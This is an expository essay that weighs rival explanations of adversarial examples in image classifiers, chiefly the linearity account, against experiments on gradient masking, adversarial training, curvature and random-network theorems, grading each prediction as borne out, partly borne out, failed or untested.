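# What competing explanations of adversarial examples predicted, and what happened

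## What the accounts must explain and how a prediction is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a trained classifier give the wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the phenomenon in deep neural networks in 2013. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of their examples, a photograph of a dog that a network called AlexNet labelled an ostrich after Szegedy's team added a faint pattern. A person sees the same dog in both pictures, and the survey exaggerates the pattern to make it visible in print.

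Researchers have proposed many explanations, or accounts, of why adversarial examples exist. An account must explain several facts. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, researchers already knew that networks with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same altered image, and that simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too. Classifiers often give these wrong answers with high confidence. Random sampling around an image rarely finds an adversarial example, although a directed search finds one easily. Training on altered images reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

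### Measuring the change and the damage

Calling a change small requires a way to measure it. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers. Its ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the size of the largest single change, however many other values change. Its ℓ2 norm, √(Σδᵢ²), is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed pictures, which stays small when many values change slightly and grows when a few change a lot.

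The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 levels. Changing every value by the full 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so a budget means little without its norm. Readers also need to know the data set to interpret a budget. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the network GoogLeNet's answer on a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, researchers commonly allow 0.3 because people can still read the digits.

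Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when the attacker may make any change within the budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined a CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% after standard training, which fits a model to unaltered examples only.

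Nobody can check every point within the budget, so in practice robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it.

Most attacks use the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the classifier's error. The standard one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. The standard many-step attack, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the budget.

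The same attacks serve as a defence. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the examples afresh at each training step and fits the model to the altered versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's adjustable parameters, L the loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) and E the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst permitted change to the image, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum on CIFAR-10 with seven gradient steps. Their network scored 87.3% on clean images, against 95.2%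 for the same design after standard training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the permitted changes were the same in all three attacks, so the ten-point spread comes entirely from how hard the attacker searched.

Results from different laboratories are comparable only if their attacks are equally strong. AutoAttack, a test suite that Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs a fixed set of attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Salvatore and colleagues studied ranked CIFAR-10 networks, and one of the stronger ones had a robust accuracy of 71.07%.

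### Gradient masking

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient points the wrong way, even when misclassified inputs are close by. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted how the loss changes with distance from an image along the gradient. In an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high. In a network with masked gradients, it spikes right next to the image and then drops, so one full-sized step lands beyond the peak, where the network still classifies the image correctly.

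The effect on measured accuracy can be large. Gomes trained CIFAR-10 networks against the one-step attack alone. One of them scored 73% under that attack at a budget of 8/255 and 0% under a many-step attack at the same budget. Another, trained and tested at 16/255, scored 88.5% under the one-step attack, well above its clean accuracy of 71%, and 0% under a many-step attack. Training had lowered the loss by making the one-step attack fail to find errors, which is easier than moving the errors further from the inputs. This happened even though nobody had designed the networks to hide their gradients.

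Many-step attacks are not always enough to measure robustness either. Gomes tested a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation, which kept 73.5% accuracy under an attack with 25 gradient steps but only 39% under AutoAttack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients. With attacks adapted to each defence, they defeated six completely and one in part. They also listed warning signs:

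- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

Any of these signs suggests masking, but their absence does not rule it out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to the increasingly common use of the list as a sufficient test.

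Masking is as much a problem for testing explanations as it is for security. Suppose an account implies that some change to a network will make it robust. A researcher makes the change, runs a gradient attack, sees high accuracy and reports that the prediction held. If the change only masked the gradient, the prediction was false and the test could not reveal it.

### The rival accounts

The main accounts fall into eight groups.

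- Linearity: networks respond to their inputs almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way add up to a large change in the output.
- Boundaries near the data: the surface that separates two classes lies at a tilt and passes close to the images, so a short step crosses it.
- High dimensions: in a space of thousands of dimensions, a classifier with even a small error rate has errors close to almost every input.
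- Too little data or too small a model: robust classification requires more examples, or larger networks, than ordinary classification does.
- Non-robust features: the perturbation changes patterns that really do predict the class, though people do not notice them.
- Superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, and an attacker exploits the overlap.
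- Failure to find robust classifiers: good robust classifiers exist, but training does not reach them, perhaps because no feasible computation could.
- Conflict with accuracy: the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are different, and training favours the first.

Newer proposals don't fit into just one of these groups. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, argue that networks base their decisions on a compressed part of the information that an optimal classifier would use. Salvatore and colleagues point to the enormous range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class, although most of these images look like noise to a person.

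No account has won general acceptance. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) called the cause an open question, as did *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024). Serban, Poll and Visser found no universally accepted hypothesis in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020). Researchers who propose their own explanations agree. Gorton and Lewis, who argue for superposition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), report no consensus on the mechanism, as did Salvatore and colleagues in March 2026.

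Akhtar and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether adversarial examples leave the region where natural images lie, and on whether better accuracy goes with better or worse robustness. They conclude that no single theory explains everything observed and that the vulnerability seems to come from several processes. If so, some of the accounts may be true together, and evidence for one need not count against another.

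### Scoring a prediction

A prediction is a result that someone derives from an account and states before the test, while an accommodation fits a result that is already known. Goodfellow and colleagues made an accommodation when they used linearity to explain why one altered image fools many networks, which Szegedy's group had already reported. They also made a prediction: if networks are nearly linear, a single gradient step, which takes little compute, should be enough to fool them. They then tested it. Accommodations have some value, since an account that could not fit the known facts would be doubtful, but a clever author can fit an account to almost any result afterwards. In this field the prediction and its test usually appear in the same paper, so an outsider cannot verify which came first. A test by a different team is therefore stronger evidence.

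A prediction's score also depends on whether rival accounts implied a different result. Nearly every account allows that adversarial training will help, so its success favours none of them. A crucial experiment is a test for which two accounts imply different results, so the outcome should rule one out.

The hardest question is whether the result follows from the account itself or from assumptions that the experimenter added. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with assumptions about the equipment, the materials and the measurement, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false.

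Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, is an example. Its designers started from the linearity account and tried to break the linearity. They replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that with ten levels, 0.35 becomes three ones followed by seven zeros. The defence seemed to work, but an encoding that jumps from one level to the next has no useful gradient, and Athalye and colleagues class it among the defences that mask gradients. When they replaced the missing gradient with a smooth approximation, the encoding without adversarial training fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

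The prediction failed, but it is less clear what the failure refutes. Linearity may not be the cause, or it may be the cause and the encoding left the network as a whole close to linear. A defender of the account can give up the added assumption that the encoding removes the linearity that matters, and keep the rest. Masking can also make a true prediction look false. If an account implies that some change will make a network more fragile, but the change also masks the gradient, measured robustness may go up. The faulty assumption in that case is that the attack was strong enough. In both cases, researchers can check the added assumption separately, by measuring the network's linearity or by attacking it with several unrelated methods.

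Each prediction gets one of four grades. It is borne out if the result came as stated, under attacks strong enough to make masking unlikely. It is partly borne out if the result held only in some settings, for some measures, or under an assumption nobody has checked. It has failed if a sound test contradicted it. It is untested if nobody has run an experiment that could have contradicted it. These grades apply to the predictions and not to the accounts that made them. A prediction that is borne out gives its account little support if rival accounts implied the same thing, and a failed prediction is limited evidence against its account if an added assumption is more likely to be wrong.

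### One attempt to test several causes together

Most experimenters test one account, usually their own. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran six controlled experiments on different suspected causes. They also set a useful standard. A defence that raises robustness by reducing some factor does not prove that the factor was responsible, so experimenters should also show that increasing the factor lowers robustness.

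Three of the experiments varied the form of the classifier. To vary linearity, Li and colleagues trained the same small network on MNIST with different penalties on large weights, keeping the layers, optimiser and training length fixed. The accuracy curves under attack crossed repeatedly, so they drew no conclusion about accuracy, but the networks clearly differed in their confidence in wrong answers. They then removed the usual requirement that a classifier's output probabilities add up to 1, which forces it to give some class a high score even when none fits. Confidence under attack fell. Accuracy was higher against weak attacks, below about ε = 0.1, but lower against stronger ones.

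In the third experiment, they replaced the network's final layer with one that compares the image's internal representation with stored patterns. This removed both the layer's linear weights and the sum requirement. Accuracy under attack settled at a clearly higher level. This is their most striking result on the form of the classifier, but also the most open to doubt, because the new layer uses bell-shaped functions that go flat far from the stored patterns, producing tiny gradients, a known cause of masking.

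The other three experiments concerned the arrangement of the classes. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues removed the training images that all ten shallow networks consistently misclassified. As controls, they used the full training set and a set with the same number of images removed at random. The classifier trained without the hard images did better under attack and slightly worse on clean images. On MNIST, robustness fell when they increased the number of classes from two to ten, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000.

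For the last experiment they built three data sets, each with eleven classes and 1,000 training images per class, and trained a network of the same design on each. The classes in the first set were photo-editing styles, so images from different classes could be closer together than images from the same class. The second set used ordinary ImageNet categories. The third used bands of brightness filled with random pixels, which kept the classes well apart. Robustness rose with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them, and was lowest for the styles and highest for the bands. When they made the bands overlap, robustness fell.

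They concluded that geometric factors tend to be the more direct causes, while statistical factors magnify the effect, especially by raising confidence in wrong answers.

All of these results rest on the one-step attack. Li and colleagues say they chose it because a strong attack might erase the contrast between classifiers. But a contrast that appears only under a weak attack may not be a difference in robustness. Gomes measured two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, both with standard training, one for 20 passes through the data and the other for 100. Under a one-step attack at 8/255 they scored 3% and 43%, but under a many-step attack both scored 0%. Gomes also found that one-step results track AutoAttack's among networks without masked gradients, so the one-step attack can be useful for ranking, but those networks differed far more in real robustness than Li's are likely to. A many-step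 attack with smaller perturbations would have kept the contrast without this risk.

The objection applies least to the brightness bands. Neighbouring bands are about 24 levels apart, so a classifier that uses average brightness can tolerate a shift of nearly 12 levels in every pixel, whatever the attack. The link between class distance and robustness therefore counts as partly borne out. However, the three data sets differ in much besides distance, which the paper partly acknowledges by proposing to generate data with a chosen ratio. The broader claim, that geometry is a more direct cause than the statistical factors, has even weaker support because it compares effects across experiments that used different images, networks and ranges of ε.

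## The linearity account

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed linearity to replace an earlier, opposing suggestion. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images and compared them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. A test set would almost never contain an input from a pocket, so a network could score well even if an attacker could find a pocket beside nearly every image. Szegedy's group offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

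The analogy doesn't explain how adversarial examples arise. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that labels a number "positive" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational. This classifier is right almost everywhere and has errors arbitrarily close to every number, but it is hard to see why training would produce such a rule. Szegedy's group had offered only the strong nonlinearity of deep networks as an explanation.

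Some of Szegedy and colleagues' own results fit the analogy badly. On MNIST, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. The average change per pixel needed to bring accuracy to zero was 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers. A linear classifier separates the classes with flat surfaces, so it cannot produce pockets.

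They also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Perturbations made for one network, averaging 0.06 per pixel, caused the other to misclassify 5.9% of images. When they enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. If the errors were confined to tiny pockets of the input space, enlarging the perturbations should have moved the images past them.

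### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow's argument starts with a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the n pixel values xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score, w·x. An attacker who changes the pixels by η shifts the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest shift by raising every pixel that has a positive weight and lowering every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full ε. In symbols, η = ε sign(w). Every term in the sum then has the same sign, and the shift is

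w·η = ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, but the shift grows with their number.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With ε = 0.25, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. If the attacker instead moves each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the terms cancel. The typical shift is then about εm√n, or 0.25 × 28 × m = 7m, if the weights are of similar size. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one has 28 times the effect. Random noise would need an ε of 7 to match it, while black and white differ by only 1. This explains why random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples and a directed search finds them easily.

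When Goodfellow's team applied the aligned perturbation to logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Larger images are not necessarily more vulnerable, because the gap between the classes' scores can also grow with image size. Some linear classifiers resist attack well.

Extending the argument to deep networks requires the further assumption that they behave almost linearly over the distances an attacker uses. The reason to expect this is that designers favour nearly linear units to make training easier. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but engineers tune them to stay mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle.

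The one-step attack follows directly. If J(x) is the loss on image x, a nearly linear network satisfies

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x)

The last term, η·∇J(x), is again a dot product, with the gradient in place of the weights. The perturbation that raises the estimated loss the most is therefore η = ε sign(∇J(x)), which raises it by ε Σ|∂J/∂xᵢ|. The attacker computes one gradient per image, whereas Szegedy's method solved an optimisation problem for each one. For logistic regression, the one-step attack gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget ε.

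The account has several testable consequences, most of which Goodfellow's team drew themselves:

- A single gradient step should fool most networks.
- Wrong answers should fill broad regions, so that going further in the same direction still gives an error.
- Averaging the outputs of many networks should not help, because an average of nearly linear functions is nearly linear.
- Different networks should make the same mistakes, because each resembles the linear classifier for the same task.
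- Training against the one-step attack should protect against stronger attacks too, because one step already finds nearly the worst perturbation.
- Networks made of less linear units should resist.

### Cheap attacks, broad regions and shared mistakes

The one-step attack worked. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates of 99.9% for softmax regression, a ten-class linear classifier, and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but the pixel values were rescaled, so this ε is not comparable with the usual 8/255. These results bear out the prediction, and gradient masking does not undermine them, because it can only make an attack look weaker than it is.

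The evidence is weaker for a stricter version of the prediction, that one large step should work almost as well as many small ones. In a two-class linear model the best direction is the same everywhere, so twenty small steps gain nothing over one large one. With ten classes the direction can change a little, but the difference should still be modest. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network at 4/255. The network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a twenty-step attack. It must therefore be considerably nonlinear even within a budget half the usual size. It is linear enough for a single step to work on many images, but not for that step to be close to the best attack.

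The linearity account predicts that errors fill broad regions. To test this, Goodfellow's team followed one MNIST image along the attack direction, varying ε. The scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight segments, and the answer stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. One image is weak evidence, but Szegedy's stretched perturbations also support the prediction, as do Gomes's plots of undefended networks, in which the loss rises and then stays high. These results bear out the prediction and are direct evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie in small pockets.

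The linearity account also correctly predicted that averaging several networks would not remove adversarial examples. If each network had its own scattered pockets of them, averaging should have smoothed them away. Goodfellow's team trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and attacked their average, which had an error rate of 91.1%. When they aimed the attack at only one of the twelve, the average still erred on 87.9% of images.

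The evidence on shared mistakes is weaker. Goodfellow's team took images that fooled a maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which classifies images by their distance from stored patterns and is much less linear. When the second classifier also made a mistake, softmax regression gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The account predicts this ordering, but 54.3% is still far above the one in nine expected from random choice among the wrong digits. The team attributed this to a strong linear component in the RBF network, which agreed with softmax regression at almost the same rate, 53.6%.

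A simpler explanation for the shared wrong answers is that some digits look alike, so any classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9. Comparing these rates with how often the classifiers agree on ordinary mistakes would help to show how much of the agreement is due to resemblance and how much to linearity. The rates also leave out images that the second classifier got right. Of all the images that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong answer on 54.6% and the RBF network on 16.0%. These results partly support the prediction, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

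The linearity account also predicts that nearly linear networks will give confident answers to meaningless images, because a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data. Goodfellow's team fed random noise to three classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the noise images, softmax regression on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. Softmax regression is the only fully linear classifier of the three, so something besides linearity must raise the maxout network's error rate.

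### Networks built to be less linear

The last prediction on the list matters most for the claim that linearity is the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that RBF networks resist adversarial examples, although their RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits under the one-step attack at ε = 0.25. They called it resistant because its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images.

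Low confidence is useful in a system that can decline to answer, but it is not the same as robust accuracy, which was at most 44.6% here. Robust accuracy may have been lower, because RBF units are bell-shaped functions of the kind that can mask gradients, and an attack that takes a single gradient step is a poor test of a network built from them.

The team also tried to build deep networks from RBF and similar units. Every version nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its own training data, so the prediction remained untested for deep networks. They suggested that there is a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack, and that better optimisation methods might one day remove it.

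Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, replaced only the last layer of an ordinary convolutional network. The new layer measures an image's distance to each class and rejects the image if it is too far from all of them. On clean MNIST, with rejection switched off, the best version scored 99.23%, against 99.06% for the ordinary network.

They ran their attacks on 100 images. When the attack aimed for any wrong answer, the network rejected most of the attacked inputs. A stronger optimisation attack aimed at a chosen wrong digit often succeeded, but it needed an average change of 0.072 per pixel, compared with 0.049 for the ordinary network. Adding random noise to the training images raised the ordinary network's figure to 0.075, so this standard precaution helped about as much as the less linear layer did. All the layers below that one still used ReLUs, so this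 was a limited test of linearity.

A more direct test came from de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, who set out to answer Goodfellow's conjecture. His unit, called RBFI, outputs

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

where wᵢ is the stored value for input i and uᵢ sets how much that input matters. Only the input with the largest weighted difference affects the output, so small changes to many inputs cannot add up. For a small ε, the most an attacker can shift a ReLU's output is ε Σ|wᵢ|, which grows with the number of inputs. For an RBFI unit the limit is (2/e) ε max uᵢ², which does not. In effect, the design replaces the n in εmn with 1.

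On clean MNIST digits, de Alfaro's four-layer RBFI network scored 96.96%, against 98.62% for a ReLU network. At ε = 0.3 it kept 93.27% under a ten-step attack that left the ReLU network with 0.06%. It also kept 93.32% under projected gradient descent with 20 random restarts, supposedly the strongest attack in the study. But that attack left the ReLU network with 67.40%, so it was plainly weak. The RBFI result was also suspect because the units are flat over much of their range. De Alfaro could not train them well with the true gradient and instead used a "pseudogradient" that stays large where the true one vanishes.

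In *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) gave the attacker the same substitute. The units differed only in name. Accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 93.27% to 78.92%, so masking had hidden some of the errors.

They then computed a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. For each test image, they calculated the range of values each unit could take if every pixel varied by up to ε, passing these ranges forward through the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct digit is above the highest possible score for every other digit, no perturbation of this size can make the network misclassify the image. The network provably keeps more than 80% accuracy at ε = 0.2, where simple attacks reduce ReLU networks to below 10%.

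This result is the best evidence that less linear units can resist adversarial examples, because gradient masking cannot produce a proof. It comes only from fully connected networks on MNIST. Nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to black or white, so a unit that responds to the single largest difference can tolerate a change of 0.2 and still distinguish ink from paper. Whether the same holds for photographs would need to be tested.

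The experiments also suggest that nonlinearity alone does not explain the gain in robustness. De Alfaro capped the scaling factors uᵢ at 3 in his main network. When he raised the cap to 10, the network became less robust, although its units were just as nonlinear. Penalizing steep responses restored most of the lost robustness.

The same penalty hardly helped ReLU networks. It cut a theoretical upper bound on their sensitivity from about 275,000 to a few hundred, but the one-step attack still defeated them. But that bound is very loose, and shrinking the weights also shrinks the gap between the classes' scores, so the attacker doesn't need to shift the scores as far.

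Thermometer encoding, the other well-known attempt to break linearity, failed once Athalye and colleagues worked around its missing gradient. The εmn argument may explain why it did worse than RBFI. The encoding converts each pixel value to one of a set of discrete levels, but an ordinary network then adds up the contributions of all the pixels. With ten levels and evenly spread pixel values, a shift of 0.031 in a chosen direction moves about three in ten values to the next level, so the attacker still has many small changes that add up. RBFI units remove the addition. The prediction that less linear networks resist adversarial examples therefore held for one design on one easy data set, and failed for another design that kept the addition.

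### Robust networks are closer to linear

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean digits and one-step adversarial examples. Its error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network of the same kind, trained on digits with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, had an error rate of 86.2% under the same attack. That fits the calculation above, in which random noise barely changes the score, so a network trained on it learns little about aligned changes.

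The protection did not extend to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against one-step attacks remain vulnerable to many-step ones, and Gomes's networks, which fell to 0%, show how complete the collapse can be. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured what happens to such a network's loss ℓ. Their measure is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and the straight-line estimate from the gradient:

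γ = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Researchers trained a large CIFAR-10 network against perturbations of up to 8/255, generating the training attacks with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 gradient steps. The gap between the loss and its linear approximation, γ, was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Training against a weak attack had made the loss so nonlinear that its gradient no longer pointed toward inputs the network misclassifies. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes preventing it with a penalty on the same kind of gap.

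So the prediction about one-step training failed. The collapse also shows that a network can be highly nonlinear and have no robustness. A defender of the account could reply that these networks started out nearly linear, and that training made them nonlinear because that was the easiest way to defeat the attack. On that view, the collapse tells us little about why standard networks are vulnerable.

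The comparison between standard and robust networks is harder to reconcile with the linearity account. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a standard CIFAR-10 network and trained it for 20 further passes on adversarial examples. Before and after, they measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes from point to point, around 100 test images. The extra training sharply reduced the curvature. It also narrowed the gap between one-step and twenty-step attacks at 4/255. The original network's accuracy was 38.0% under one step and 0.2% under twenty, while the retrained network's was 61.0% and 56.9%. The robust network was therefore the more linear of the two, and they presented this as a direct reply to Goodfellow's claim that networks are "too linear".

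They supported the link with a calculation. Suppose that near an image the loss is well described by its gradient, of length g, and a largest curvature ν, and that the loss must rise by c before the answer changes. Then the smallest successful perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, has a length of at least

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = 1 and c = 1, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature ν goes to zero, is 0.5 when ν = 4, and is 0.33 when ν = 12. The distance shrinks because curvature makes the loss rise faster than it would from the gradient at the image alone. The calculation holds that gradient fixed, so it doesn't show whether a steep straight slope is worse than a gentle curved one.

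To test whether low curvature itself improves robustness or is only a side effect of adversarial training, Moosavi-Dezfooli's team trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy under a twenty-step attack from 0% to 36.3%. Adversarial training reached 43.7% with the same network design. With a larger network, the penalty reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%.

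Qin and colleagues penalised γ and the size of the gradient term together. Under their strongest attack, their larger network reached 52.81% accuracy, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training with the same design. They also attacked the published curvature-penalised network. It kept 37.57% accuracy, so masking did not explain its robustness. The two teams are not fully independent, since Alhussein Fawzi was on both, but other work agrees with them. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that units with low curvature largely prevent the overfitting that often spoils adversarial training, and *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) links low curvature to greater robustness.

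The curvature results conflict with Goodfellow's argument less than they seem to, because that argument concerns the network's scores, while the results mostly concern the loss, which is a curved function of the scores. Suppose a perfectly linear two-class classifier gives the correct class a score of 5, and an attacker can shift that score by 15. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.007 before the attack and 10 after it, but the gradient at the original image predicts a loss of only 0.11. The difference, γ, is about 9.9, roughly what Qin's team found in networks that had collapsed, even though the score here is exactly linear.

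A nearly linear loss around a correctly classified image means something else: the loss is nearly flat. Loss cannot fall below zero, so it cannot drop far when the attacker's perturbation δ is reversed. It follows that

δ·∇ℓ(x) ≤ ℓ(x) + γ

If the network is confident and correct, ℓ(x) is close to zero. If γ is also small, the slope must be small in every direction the attacker can take. Penalising the curvature of the loss therefore also limits how strongly the network responds to many small changes, which is the danger in the εmn argument.

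This reconciles the curvature results with the arithmetic, but not with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A standard network's scores must curve as well as its loss, because the shape of the loss alone cannot explain the large gap between one-step and twenty-step attacks. In a two-class linear model, the loss would curve without changing the best attack direction.

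### Theorems on random networks

Support for linearity has come from mathematicians studying networks with random weights, the state of a network before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analysed networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x)

with k hidden units, random weight vectors wⱼ, random signs aⱼ and a fixed nonlinear function ψ. The sign of f(x) is the network's answer. They took inputs with d values and length √d, and showed that three things hold with high probability. The output f(x) is of ordinary size, neither growing nor shrinking with d. So is the length of the gradient. And the gradient hardly changes as long as the input moves by much less than √d.

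A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign. Relative to the input's length, the step shrinks as 1/√d, which is about 2% for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), up to a constant factor. The result holds for smooth functions ψ, and for ReLUs if the hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input. In both cases, the width must not grow exponentially with d. Bubeck's team describe the result as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis.

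Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is vastly wider than another. They also found that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so its answer never changes and it has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a wider range of functions ψ.

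Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, showed that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, the type most often used for images, when their weights are random. The proof does not involve linearity. Rotating the input does not change the statistics of a random network. If the units are also odd functions, so that reversing the input reverses the output, then the network gives a positive answer for exactly half of all rotated versions of an image and a negative answer for the other half (ignoring outputs of exactly zero). In a high-dimensional space, any set that large comes close to almost every point, so an image with one answer nearly always has a close neighbour with the other. The perturbation is again about 1/√d of the image's length.

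For odd units, Daniely's proof does not limit the width or depth of the layers after the first, and it never requires the network to be nearly linear. Random networks can therefore have adversarial examples for a reason other than linearity. But his method shows only that these examples exist, not how to find them. Local linearity explains why one gradient step is enough to find them.

None of these theorems covers a trained network. A random network has no correct answers, so its "adversarial example" is just a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason. Experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that trained networks are at best partly similar to random ones. A random network is so close to linear that one step flips its output, but a trained network still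 classified 38% of images correctly after a one-step attack of size 4/255.

### Sufficient for errors, but not shown to be the cause

Goodfellow's team made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, is sound. The arithmetic proves it for a linear classifier whose weights are large in total compared with the gap between its classes, and the theorems of Bubeck and Bartlett show that near-linearity has the same effect in many random networks. This refutes the idea that adversarial examples require extreme nonlinearity.

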